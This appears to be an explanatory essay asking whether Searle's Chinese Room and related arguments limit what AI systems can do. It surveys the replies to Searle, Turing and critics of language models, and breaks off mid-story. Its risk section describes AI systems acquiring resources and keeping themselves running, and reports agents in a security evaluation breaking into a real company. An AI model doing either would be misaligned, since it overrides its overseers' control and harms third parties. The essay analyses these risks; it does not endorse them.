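# What debates about the Chinese Room, general intelligence and modular minds imply for building capable AI

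## The three arguments and what it means for them to matter to AI builders

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or recognising a face. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether such machines could think, whether any intelligence is truly general, and whether human thought comes from one broad ability or many special ones. Three arguments from these disputes recur in discussions of how far AI can go. Some writers use them to argue that general AI will fail, while others dismiss them as irrelevant to building AI.

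The oldest of the three is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself in a locked room, answering written questions in Chinese by matching the shapes of symbols. His answers were perfect, but he didn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position because it has syntax (the form of symbols and the rules for handling them) but no semantics (what the symbols mean). His standard for understanding was demanding. For Searle, a system understands only if it has mental states that are about things in their own right, and not just because an outsider interprets them that way. Philosophers call this property intentionality, and Searle later tied it to consciousness.

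Another argument is that all intelligence is narrow, including human intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, contend that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history but is far weaker than programs that are not especially hard to write. They conclude that "general" is the wrong goal for AI, and that researchers should aim for systems that quickly learn the tasks people care about.

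The last argument is that a mind is a collection of modules, parts that each specialise in one kind of problem, such as recognising faces or working out the grammar of a sentence. Its supporters disagree on whether modules must be innate, or sealed off from information elsewhere in the mind. Some people conclude that one uniform learning mechanism will never match a human mind, and that engineers will have to build many specialised parts instead. A mild version of the premise is widely accepted. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, mentions in passing that the human brain has systems and modules with different but interconnected functions.

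### Strong, weak, narrow and general AI

Much confusion in these debates comes from the word "strong", which Searle used to separate two claims. Weak AI is the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, because they let researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", and that its program therefore explains human thought. Searle did not object to weak AI. He also thought that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, and he allowed that an artefact with causal powers equal to a brain's would think too. He denied only that running a program is enough to make a machine think.

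Narrow and general AI, by contrast, are kinds of system, distinguished by the range of tasks they can do. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another Google DeepMind paper, calls a system narrow if it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It rates performance separately from breadth, so AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gets the top performance rating but is still narrow. The paper classed ChatGPT as general in September 2023 but put it at the lowest performance level on its scale for AI, because ChatGPT matched skilled adults at short essays and simple code but fell short on most other tasks. That rating applies to the systems of that year, but the distinction between breadth and performance does not depend on it.

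General AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The term has since gained more definitions. In the broad sense, an AGI is a system that handles roughly the range of cognitive tasks people handle, including new ones. That definition is enough to distinguish AGI from Searle's strong AI.

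Many people also use "strong AI" as a name for human-level machines. Goldfeder and colleagues note that Nils Nilsson used the term in 2005 where later authors would say AGI. Course notes from Simon Fraser University define strong AI as a system that can do everything a human can do, and weak AI as one that does something at least as well as a human. A chess program is weak AI by that definition, but no program is weak AI in Searle's sense, because he used the term for a thesis about what computers are good for. Students of Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, have to explain how the narrow/general distinction differs from the philosophical debate about weak and strong AI. A survey, *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), likewise calls AGI "fundamentally different" from strong AI, and reserves the latter term for systems with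 real mental states and subjective experiences.

Even if Searle was entirely right that strong AI is false, it doesn't follow that human-level AI is impossible. The inference looks valid only because "strong AI" can mean either the thesis Searle attacked or human-level AI.

A system can be general without having a mind, or have a mind without being general. A program that kept accounts, drafted contracts, translated between forty languages and learned an unfamiliar card game from the rulebook would be general by any ordinary standard. Searle would still deny that it understands anything, since he meant his argument to cover every program and said that a programmed computer's understanding is zero, not partial. For the opposite case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions a robot that might have the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without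 understanding language. Searle credited animals with intentionality and traced it to their brains. On his view, a robot with an artificial organ that duplicated the relevant powers of a dog's brain would have a mind, even if it could only herd sheep. Nobody knows how to make such an organ, but the example only has to be possible in principle.

### A claim about behaviour alone

Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture of 1975, put forward a hypothesis about intelligence that leaves minds in Searle's sense out of account. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, both of Carnegie-Mellon University, had by then worked together for more than twenty years on programs that solve problems. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, joined into larger expressions, together with processes that create,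 modify, reproduce and destroy those expressions. Two further conditions connect the symbols to something:

- An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.
- The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out.

General-purpose computers come close to being physical symbol systems. Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence (sufficiency), and that anything generally intelligent, including people, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system (necessity).

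Under their definition, a system is capable of general intelligent action if, in any real situation, it can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. Observers can recognise such action "by its effects", whatever kind of agent performs it. The definition doesn't mention understanding or experience. Even designation, the nearest thing to meaning in the theory, is defined by what the system can do to or about an object. Searle could therefore have accepted that symbol systems are sufficient for all this behaviour and still have denied that any of them understands.

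Newell and Simon described the hypothesis as empirical and said that it could be false. To refute its "sufficient" half, one would have to find something people do that no symbol system could be organised to do. Searle cites and targets their 1963 claim that the cognition they attributed to computers was exactly the same as that of human beings, but the 1975 hypothesis does not depend on that claim.

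### From hand-written programs to language models

Newell, Simon and Searle were writing about programs built by hand. Researchers picked a kind of task that calls for intelligence and wrote a program for it, and Newell and Simon acknowledged that each major new project took substantial work to build. Searle's main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burned to a crisp and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never said so. It could do this because its programmers had given it a "script", a representation of the sort of thing people know about restaurants.

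A large language model gets its knowledge in a different way. It is a neural network, which in practice means a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network combines these lists through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for every token that might come next. At the start the weights are random and so are the predictions. Training then consists of showing the network enormous amounts of text and, after each batch, nudging every weight in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the average, over all positions in the text, of

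−log p(actual next token | preceding tokens).

If the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, its penalty at that position is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69. Nobody writes a restaurant script for the network, but training favours weights that somehow reflect what happens in restaurants, because those weights make text about restaurants easier to predict.

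After this first stage, developers usually train the model further. They show it examples of good answers, reward the responses that human judges or other programs prefer, and set it tasks with checkable results, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code. Many models now also take images as input.

Running the model is simpler, and the weights normally stay fixed. The network takes the user's text and computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. Developers also build a harness around the model, which is software that supplies instructions, memory and tools such as a web browser, and organises the work on long tasks. Burnell and colleagues argue that evaluators should test this whole system, because the bare model is hard to separate out and would not show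 how the product performs in use. They admit that the intelligence people attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

Language models differ from the older programs in two notable ways. They are broader, since the same training procedure yields a model that can discuss restaurants, contracts and chess, with no separate program for each. They are also harder to understand. Newell and Simon could say that researchers can look inside the programs of their day and find a flaw after a few runs. A language model contains billions of unlabeled numbers, and working out what they do is a research field of its own.

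Both kinds of program run on digital computers, and a person could carry out every step of either on paper, as the person in Searle's room does. For a model with 100 billion weights, a single token takes roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications, which would take more than 6,000 years at one per second, but Searle's argument does not depend on speed.

### When an argument matters to builders

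An argument matters to people who build AI if its truth would do at least one of the following:

- (a) rule out some behaviour in any machine that could be built;
- (b) favour one design over another;
- (c) show that a test measures the wrong thing.

The test is what would follow if the argument were true, which leaves open whether it is. An argument may be sound, and important to philosophers or to people who worry about the moral status of machines, without making any difference to an engineer.

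**Ruling out a behaviour.** The clearest example is a result from the mathematics of computation, which Alan Turing helped to found in the 1930s. No program can determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a second program that takes the text of any program, runs the checker to see whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, looping forever if the checker reports "stops" and stopping if it reports "loops". Given its own text, this second program stops exactly when the checker reports that it does not. The checker is therefore wrong in at least one case, and no improvement in hardware or training can change that. It is not enough for condition (a) that today's machines fail at a task. In 1975 Newell and Simon observed that no system,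 human or machine, had a procedure for generating winning chess moves directly. The chess computer Deep Blue later played well enough without one that Morris and colleagues placed it at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

**Favouring a design.** Chess also gives a simple example of (b). If a player has about 30 legal moves in each position, looking ahead ten moves (five by each side) means examining 30<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 600 trillion, lines of play. A program that follows only the three most promising moves at each step examines 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049. Because real machines have limited time, this difference is a reason to build programs that search selectively, as Newell and Simon recommended, though it does not make any particular move impossible to find. Their symbol system hypothesis also meets condition (b), because if symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence,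 a team that wants general intelligence should spend its budget only on them.

**Exposing a bad test.** An AI system can score well on a test while knowing very little, because its training text may include the published questions and answers. Burnell and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep test items private, since success on items a system has already seen is unlikely to indicate general intelligence. An argument that a given test has leaked would matter to builders immediately, because they would be using misleading scores to choose between designs.

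Whether an argument meets condition (c) depends on what the test is meant to measure. Turing proposed in 1950 that a computer able to pass for a human in written conversation should count as intelligent. If Searle's argument is correct, passing this test does not establish understanding, but the test may still be a good measure of how well a machine converses. Like Turing, Morris and colleagues separate whether a machine can think from what it can do, and they define AGI by what it can do. For a builder, a test measures the wrong thing when good scores on it fail to predict good work on the machine's intended tasks. Searle's argument would therefore meet condition (c) for builders only if a lack of understanding, as he defined it, affected that work.

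## The view that Searle's argument leaves capability untouched

Many AI researchers think that even if Searle is right about the Chinese Room, his argument makes no difference to what their machines can do. Searle mostly agreed. The case for this view rests mainly on an assumption in his story, that the room answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would.

### The room and its rulebook

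Searle used the Chinese Room to test two claims that supporters of strong AI made about Roger Schank's restaurant program. They said that the program literally understood the stories it answered questions about, and that its workings explained how people understand stories. (Searle said he was not attributing these claims to Schank.) Searle asked what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the program did.

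Searle imagined receiving three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch to the symbols in another. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. The rules also tell him which symbols to hand back in response to the third batch. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". Searle is therefore doing by hand what Schank's computer did when it used a script to answer questions about a story.

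The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his Chinese answers are as good as his English ones. Nobody reading them could tell that he doesn't speak Chinese. But although he knows that the English story is about a man and a hamburger, all he knows about the Chinese one is that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle".

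Searle concluded that running the program does not produce understanding, since he has everything the program could give a computer and still understands nothing. He allowed that the program might help to explain human understanding, but said that nobody had given the slightest reason to believe it does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Searle's idea of a person acting as a computer to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine" for playing chess. A person follows written instructions for turning one string of symbols into another, and the strings record chess moves. The person need not know how to play chess, or even that a game is going on. An opponent would still have to respond to the moves the instructions produced.

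### The argument in three premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated the argument for readers of *Scientific American* as a short proof. He had used the same three premises in a book of 1984:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is not the same thing as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.

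It follows, he argued, that running a program is not enough to give anything a mind.

By "formal" Searle meant that a program's rules do not specify what its symbols stand for or what they are made of. The rules might have a machine write one digit, move along its tape and erase another. The same program can run on silicon chips or, in principle, on old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills. Mental contents are what thoughts are about. When someone thinks about the last presidential election, certain words may go through their mind, but the words are about the election only because the person attaches meanings to them.

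The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The room supports it, since the man has all the syntax and none of the semantics. Searle also argued for it with a case in which the programmers mean the symbols as Chinese, the man gets bored and treats them as chess moves, and someone looking through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. The man handles the symbols the same way under all three interpretations, so his handling cannot be what gives them one meaning rather than another.

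One objection to the proof, made by several philosophers cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a running computer is a physical machine whose voltages cause other voltages, and not just syntax. David Chalmers made the point with a parody, arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle agreed that computers have physical effects, such as the heat and humming noise his own gave off. But supporters of strong AI hold that the program alone makes the mind, whatever the hardware. If a computer did produce consciousness the way it produces heat, the cause would be its physics rather than its program.

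The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland disputed the third premise. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. They thought Searle could be making the same mistake about symbols and meaning. Searle replied that the comparison fails because electromagnetism is a physical process with effects that scientists can investigate, whereas 0s and 1s, as symbols, have no physical powers to discover.

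Philosophers still disagree about who won these exchanges, but the outcome hardly matters for capability, because both sides take the machine's performance as given.

### Perfect answers from the start

None of the three premises is about what a machine can do, and neither is the conclusion. In the story, Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and everything he says after that is about a system that already performs that well.

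Sometimes people assume a thing in order to show that it is impossible. The proof that no program can reliably detect endless loops works this way. Searle's argument doesn't treat perfect Chinese answers like that. A version set out by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the structure clear:

- If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby understands Chinese.
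- Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
- Therefore strong AI is false.

If Searle's argument works, it shows that running a program is not enough for understanding. The argument assumes that a program could hold a conversation in Chinese. If none could, Searle would have nothing to run in the room, and strong AI would fail for a reason unrelated to his argument.

Searle's conclusion implies a limit on behaviour only if some task requires understanding in his sense. His own scenario assumes that written conversation does not. Anyone who thinks a program must understand in order to converse perfectly therefore rejects Searle's starting point and cannot use his argument as support.

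A simulated mind can do real work, though Searle's comparisons between minds and the weather may suggest otherwise. He pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet and that a simulated fire burns nothing down, so we should not expect a simulation of understanding to understand. But the result of a calculation is a number rather than a physical substance like water, so a computer can produce it. Searle's own example was a computer that types "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?". He said it has no idea that "4" means 4, but the answer is still correct, and an accountant could use it. The same is true of a translation, a chess move or working code.

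Searle's assumption that the program answers perfectly was once criticized as too generous to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Damper, who in 2001 dismissed the thought experiment because a program able to pass the Turing test was so far off that it amounted to science fiction. The assumption is much less fanciful now that language models can, as the encyclopedia notes, write college-level essays and pass professional exams. The encyclopedia also suggests that if machines come to use language as well as people in every context, "real" understanding will be "undetectable, causally inert, and irrelevant" to the purposes for which people use language.

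Searle would have objected to calling understanding "causally inert". In his view, people answer a question about a hamburger because they know what the words mean, so understanding plays a large causal role in what people do. He claimed that a program could reach the same answer without understanding. He assumed, but did not try to prove, that such a program could answer in perfect Chinese. Whether a system whose symbols have no grounding in perception or action could do so in practice is an empirical question, and other critics of AI are much more doubtful.

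### Searle, Turing and the engineers

Searle explicitly separated capability from understanding. He wrote that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and he took his paper to show that a system could also match a native speaker's inputs and outputs without intentionality. He was impatient with people who say that computers may do arithmetic but will never fall in love or have a sense of humour, and he thought AI researchers were right to accuse them of moving the goalposts. It is easy to program a computer to print "I love you, Suzy", but Searle held that the computer understands arithmetic no more than it understands love.

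Searle was still saying this in 2014, in his review *What Your Computer Can't Know* for The New York Review of Books. He wrote that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. For example, he argued that if a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, it does not matter for those purposes that it is completely unconscious.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took a similar position thirty years before the Chinese Room. He began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with questions about how well a machine could play, because he found the original "too meaningless to deserve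 discussion".

Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think the mystery had to be solved before his question could be answered. He predicted that within about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This prediction is about how often interrogators make mistakes, so Searle's argument has no bearing on whether it is true. The two men disagree about what a machine's success would mean. Searle thought that passing the test proves nothing about understanding, while Turing thought the test was a better question than whether machines can think.

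Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, was blunter in *The threats to computing science* (1984), a talk he gave at a conference in Texas. He said the question of whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Whether a submarine's movement through water counts as swimming depends on how English speakers use the verb, and nobody designing a submarine needs to know. The comparison is not quite fair to Searle, who held that whether something understands is a fact that doesn't depend on how people use a word. But even if there were a similar fact about swimming, a naval engineer could still design the hull in the same way.

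The field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, holds that Searle's argument doesn't obstruct mainstream AI research, because the argument sets no limit on how intelligently a machine can behave. Chalmers reached the same conclusion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), a paper about machines that might greatly exceed human intelligence. He set Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. He argued that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

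Searle thought that the Chinese Room argument was decisive, Chalmers thinks that it fails, and Dijkstra thought that the whole question was idle. Yet they all expect the argument to make no difference to performance, which is some evidence that this view doesn't depend on first deciding whether the argument is sound.

### What the replies to Searle would change for a builder

In much of the literature on the Chinese Room, philosophers reply to Searle by attributing understanding to something other than the man, or by proposing to add something to the room. If one of these replies succeeded, Searle would be wrong about strong AI or about some particular kind of machine, but it is less obvious that anyone would build machines differently as a result.

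The systems reply holds that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle added that if taking in information, processing it and giving out results were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too. Jack Copeland (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) objects that something inside the man's head could understand Chinese even though the man does not, just as parts of people's brains solve equations that let them catch cricket balls.

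The rulebook and the answers are the same whichever side of this exchange is right. The reasons for testing a model together with its harness concern performance, so they hold even if no part of the system understands anything.

According to the **virtual mind reply**, running the program could create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system as a whole. John McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) gave an early version. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called the man Mr. Hyde and the process in his head Dr. Jekyll. He wrote that everyone agrees Hyde does not understand Chinese, but that Jekyll might, provided that certain other conditions for understanding hold. The philosopher David Cole later strengthened the case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have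 for breakfast?", the answers will not describe Searle, the man in the room. A single program might also answer questions in Chinese and in Korean as if two people with different memories were replying.

Searle had already rejected the idea of a second subsystem that understands Chinese. He said it would know only which meaningless shapes follow which others, so it would understand Chinese no better than the man does. A language-model developer can agree with either side and still make a single model answer as a cheerful tutor in one conversation and a terse programmer in another. The developer chooses these characters based on what users want from them. If each character really were a mind, there might be moral reasons to treat it differently, but being a mind would not in itself make it write better code.

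**The robot reply.** Other critics concede that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but propose putting it in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Its symbols would then have causal links to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the camera only supplies more symbols. He imagined himself inside the robot's head, receiving some Chinese symbols from the camera and sending out others that move the limbs. He would be running the robot without knowing that it existed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the head is the wrong kind of causal connection, and that its failure does not show that every other kind would fail.

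Adding a camera changes what the machine can do, whereas deciding which part of the room understands does not. A computer with no camera cannot check whether a hamburger is burned. Searle described the robot in the robot reply as perceiving, walking and hammering nails, or doing something very like these, and he never denied that it could. A builder should therefore give a cooking machine sensors even if Searle is entirely right, and may not need them for a machine that checks tax returns even if Fodor is right.

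In the **brain simulator reply**, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering the questions. Denying that the program understands would then seem to mean denying that the speaker does. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one pipe for each connection between neurons. The right Chinese answers come out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. Searle said the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal power to produce mental states. He also found the reply odd coming from AI researchers, since he had taken the point of strong AI to be that one can understand the mind without studying the brain.

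In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually replacing the cells of your brain, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. On Searle's view, he wrote, you would "keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now" but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Many readers take this as a reason to reject Searle's view, but the important part for an engineer is that the speech stays the same.

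The Churchlands made a milder version of the reply that bears on today's systems. They agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's, but thought that networks modelled loosely on the brain might be different. Searle answered with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who know no Chinese and each do the work of part of a network. He also argued that a machine working one step at a time can compute any function that a parallel machine can, so a man in a room could do the network's work alone. Language models are networks of this kind, so his argument applies to them as much as to Schank's program. Searle granted that such networks have interesting advantages for simulating the brain, but said that these were irrelevant to his dispute with strong AI. Developers chose neural networks over hand-written scripts because the networks worked better, and nothing in Searle's argument suggests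 that they should have chosen otherwise.

Searle's conclusion would matter directly to one kind of builder, someone whose goal is to make a mind. Some critics told Searle that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal powers understanding requires. He had no objection, except that this was no longer the thesis he had set out to refute. His 1990 article compares the task to replacing a petrol engine with an electric one, which can use a different mechanism but needs at least as much power. Anyone trying to build a mind should therefore not rely on software alone. This design advice is very incomplete, because Searle said that science is largely ignorant of how brains produce mental states, and he could not tell a builder which properties of the brain to copy.

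### How long the man would take

Searle's story assumes a man who answers questions at a reasonable pace. With a modern language model as the rulebook, he would be very far from that. A rough rule is that a model performs one multiplication and one addition with each of its weights for every token it processes. For a model with 70 billion weights,

2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations per token.

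Working without sleep at one operation a second, the man would need about 4,400 years for each token. A question and answer totalling 20 tokens would take him nearly 89,000 years. If he first memorised the rulebook, as Searle's answer to the systems reply requires, just reading its 70 billion numbers at one a second would take about 2,200 years.

Sharing the work among many people would make it much faster. Before Searle's paper appeared, the philosopher Ned Block imagined the whole population of China acting as the neurons of a single brain. If 1.4 billion people shared the model's arithmetic and passed results to one another instantly, they could produce a token every 100 seconds. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second could do the same arithmetic in 1.4 milliseconds.

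Several critics think that numbers like these undermine the story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett holds that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in any practical sense. Steven Pinker uses the Churchlands' magnet example to make a point about intuition. Waving a magnet by hand produces electromagnetic waves too slow for anyone to see as light, and he says Searle has similarly slowed computation until nobody would call it understanding. Tim Maudlin disagrees that slowness rules out thought. The encyclopedia adds that people who met aliens that thought a thousand times faster would not conclude that they themselves had never understood their own languages.

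Pinker's point is a good reason to distrust the reaction that the man, or the room, obviously understands nothing, but it doesn't show that the reaction is wrong. Dennett's point is awkward for strong AI. If the chip is intelligent and the man is not, although both run the same program, then running the program is not enough, which is what Searle set out to prove.

Dennett is right about capability, though. A man who needs 4,400 years to produce each token cannot hold a conversation, but a chip that runs the same program at a few milliseconds per token can. On Searle's view, neither understands a word. The difference in what they can do comes entirely from speed, which engineers already measure and pay for. They don't need a theory of understanding to know that a chatbot should reply quickly.

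### Whether a machine needs desires to be dangerous

In the 2014 review, which covered Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle made a claim that his earlier argument had not required. Bostrom, a philosopher, had warned that machines much more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle accepted that behaviour is enough for many purposes, but not for assessing this threat. He argued that if people fear a superintelligence with malicious motives, the motives have to be real, and that they cannot be real without consciousness. Because computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", he concluded, there is no real danger of their rising up and killing everyone by themselves. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from MIRI, a research institute that shares Bostrom's concerns, quotes this reasoning at length.

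Forumite (2022), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, observed in *Searle vs Bostrom* that if this is correct, many people working on AI risk are perhaps wasting their time.

Searle's own thought experiment suggests that a system needs no motives to be dangerous. He argued that a system could produce everything a Chinese speaker would say without understanding Chinese. By the same reasoning, a system could do everything a maliciously motivated superintelligence would do without having any motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, though for another purpose, in which a giant robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits in a room following the program that controls it. Searle is not guilty of homicide, since he has no idea what he is doing. If he is right about programs, the robot doesn't want anything either, but it still destroys much of the city.

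MIRI argues that Bostrom was worried about a machine that is very good at making and testing predictions, and at generating sequences of actions and ranking them by how well they lead to a specified outcome. On this reading, his worry did not involve malice. Chess programs already do a little of what he described. Searle had insisted that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of its queen or of anything else. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a life-sized chessboard with a robotic knight that Deep Blue controls. Someone in that position would care about which outcomes the machine tends to bring about, and how good it is at bringing them about, much more than about whether it meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

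In a comment that MIRI reproduces, the AI researcher Stuart Russell describes how an AI system could cause harm. Its objective may not capture everything people value, and a capable system will also tend to acquire resources and keep itself running, because both help with almost any task. Russell says that if a system can set *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those. Suppose a program runs a factory and its objective counts only the goods produced. Treating waste uses power that could go into making goods, so the best plan by that measure is to treat none and release it all into the river. The waste would kill fish, and we could explain their deaths without assuming that the program was hostile.

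Ordinary software has already caused losses in this way. MIRI recounts that in 2012, faulty trading code at Knight Capital made millions of automated decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm 440 million dollars. In July 2026, according to the AI testing organisation METR, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was real whether or not the agents had desires in Searle's sense.

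None of this shows that superintelligent machines will be dangerous. As MIRI lays it out, Bostrom's argument depends on faulty code having real consequences, as it did at Knight Capital. It also depends on engineers being able to build something like Deep Blue that works on the physical world in general, and on that machine being competent even when its code differs from what they intended. People can reasonably dispute those last two assumptions, but they are about engineering, and none of the three requires a machine to be conscious. Bostrom himself had called the question of true intentionality irrelevant to his concerns in a footnote.

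Searle's position still matters somewhat for assigning blame. He found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognise, and on his view only that person would have murderous intentions. That might matter a great deal to a court, but it would be less useful to someone deciding how to secure the robots.

A defender of Searle could try to rescue his conclusion by arguing that machines need consciousness to plan well. MIRI admits that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. If it were true, unconscious machines would be safe because they would be incompetent. But Searle could not have made this argument without abandoning the Chinese Room, because the man in the room gives perfect answers in a language he does not understand.

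## The view that a lack of understanding limits what systems can do

Searle stipulated that his room gives perfect answers, and asked only whether anything in it understands them. Other critics of AI doubt that anyone could build such a room, because they expect a machine without understanding to answer badly sooner or later. If they are right, capable AI requires understanding, and builders need to know how to supply it.

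### Four predictions of failure

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people rely in everyday life on know-how they have never put into words. A restaurant customer knows how loudly to talk and when a joke with the waiter would be rude. Programmers who try to write this down find that each rule needs another rule for when to apply it, and so on without end. Dreyfus therefore predicted that programs built from explicit facts and rules would fail at everyday language, where almost anything can be relevant. He also doubted that programs could reach the highest level of chess by checking one move after another, because strong players see at once which part of the board matters. Deep Blue proved him wrong about chess, but his prediction about hand-written common sense held up much better. Neural networks avoid the endless rules because nobody writes rules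 for them. Dreyfus accepted this in the 1992 edition of his book, but thought a network would generalise as people do only if it had similar needs and a similar body.

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, named the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown words. Harnad's solution is to learn some words by learning to recognise what they name. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can then recognise her first zebra if told that it looks like a horse with stripes. In a later blog post, *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, Harnad uses the term "MinSet" for the smallest set of words from which all the others can be defined. He argues that a robot can match human abilities only by building up from categories it learns through its senses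 and movements. This prediction is about robots, so it could be true even if a machine with no body wrote perfect English.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took the phrase "the barrier of meaning" from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota and used it in a 2018 newspaper article and in later writing. She pointed to systems for vision, speech and translation that did well on average but made mistakes no person would make. She expected them to remain brittle as long as they lacked humanlike understanding, so that small changes to their input would still cause errors and attackers could easily fool them. A high average score does not refute this prediction, because it is about reliability.

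Language models became the target in 2020, when the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller published a paper on what a system can learn from text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. In their notation it is

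M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that someone can use it to communicate. "Open the window!" pairs with the speaker's wish to have a particular window open. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*. Bender and Koller claim that a model whose training data contain only form cannot learn this relation, and that it "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Nothing in their definition mentions consciousness, so their kind of understanding is much closer to functional understanding than to Searle's.

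### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller illustrate the claim with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time O learns to predict B's replies and notices which words turn up in similar contexts. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

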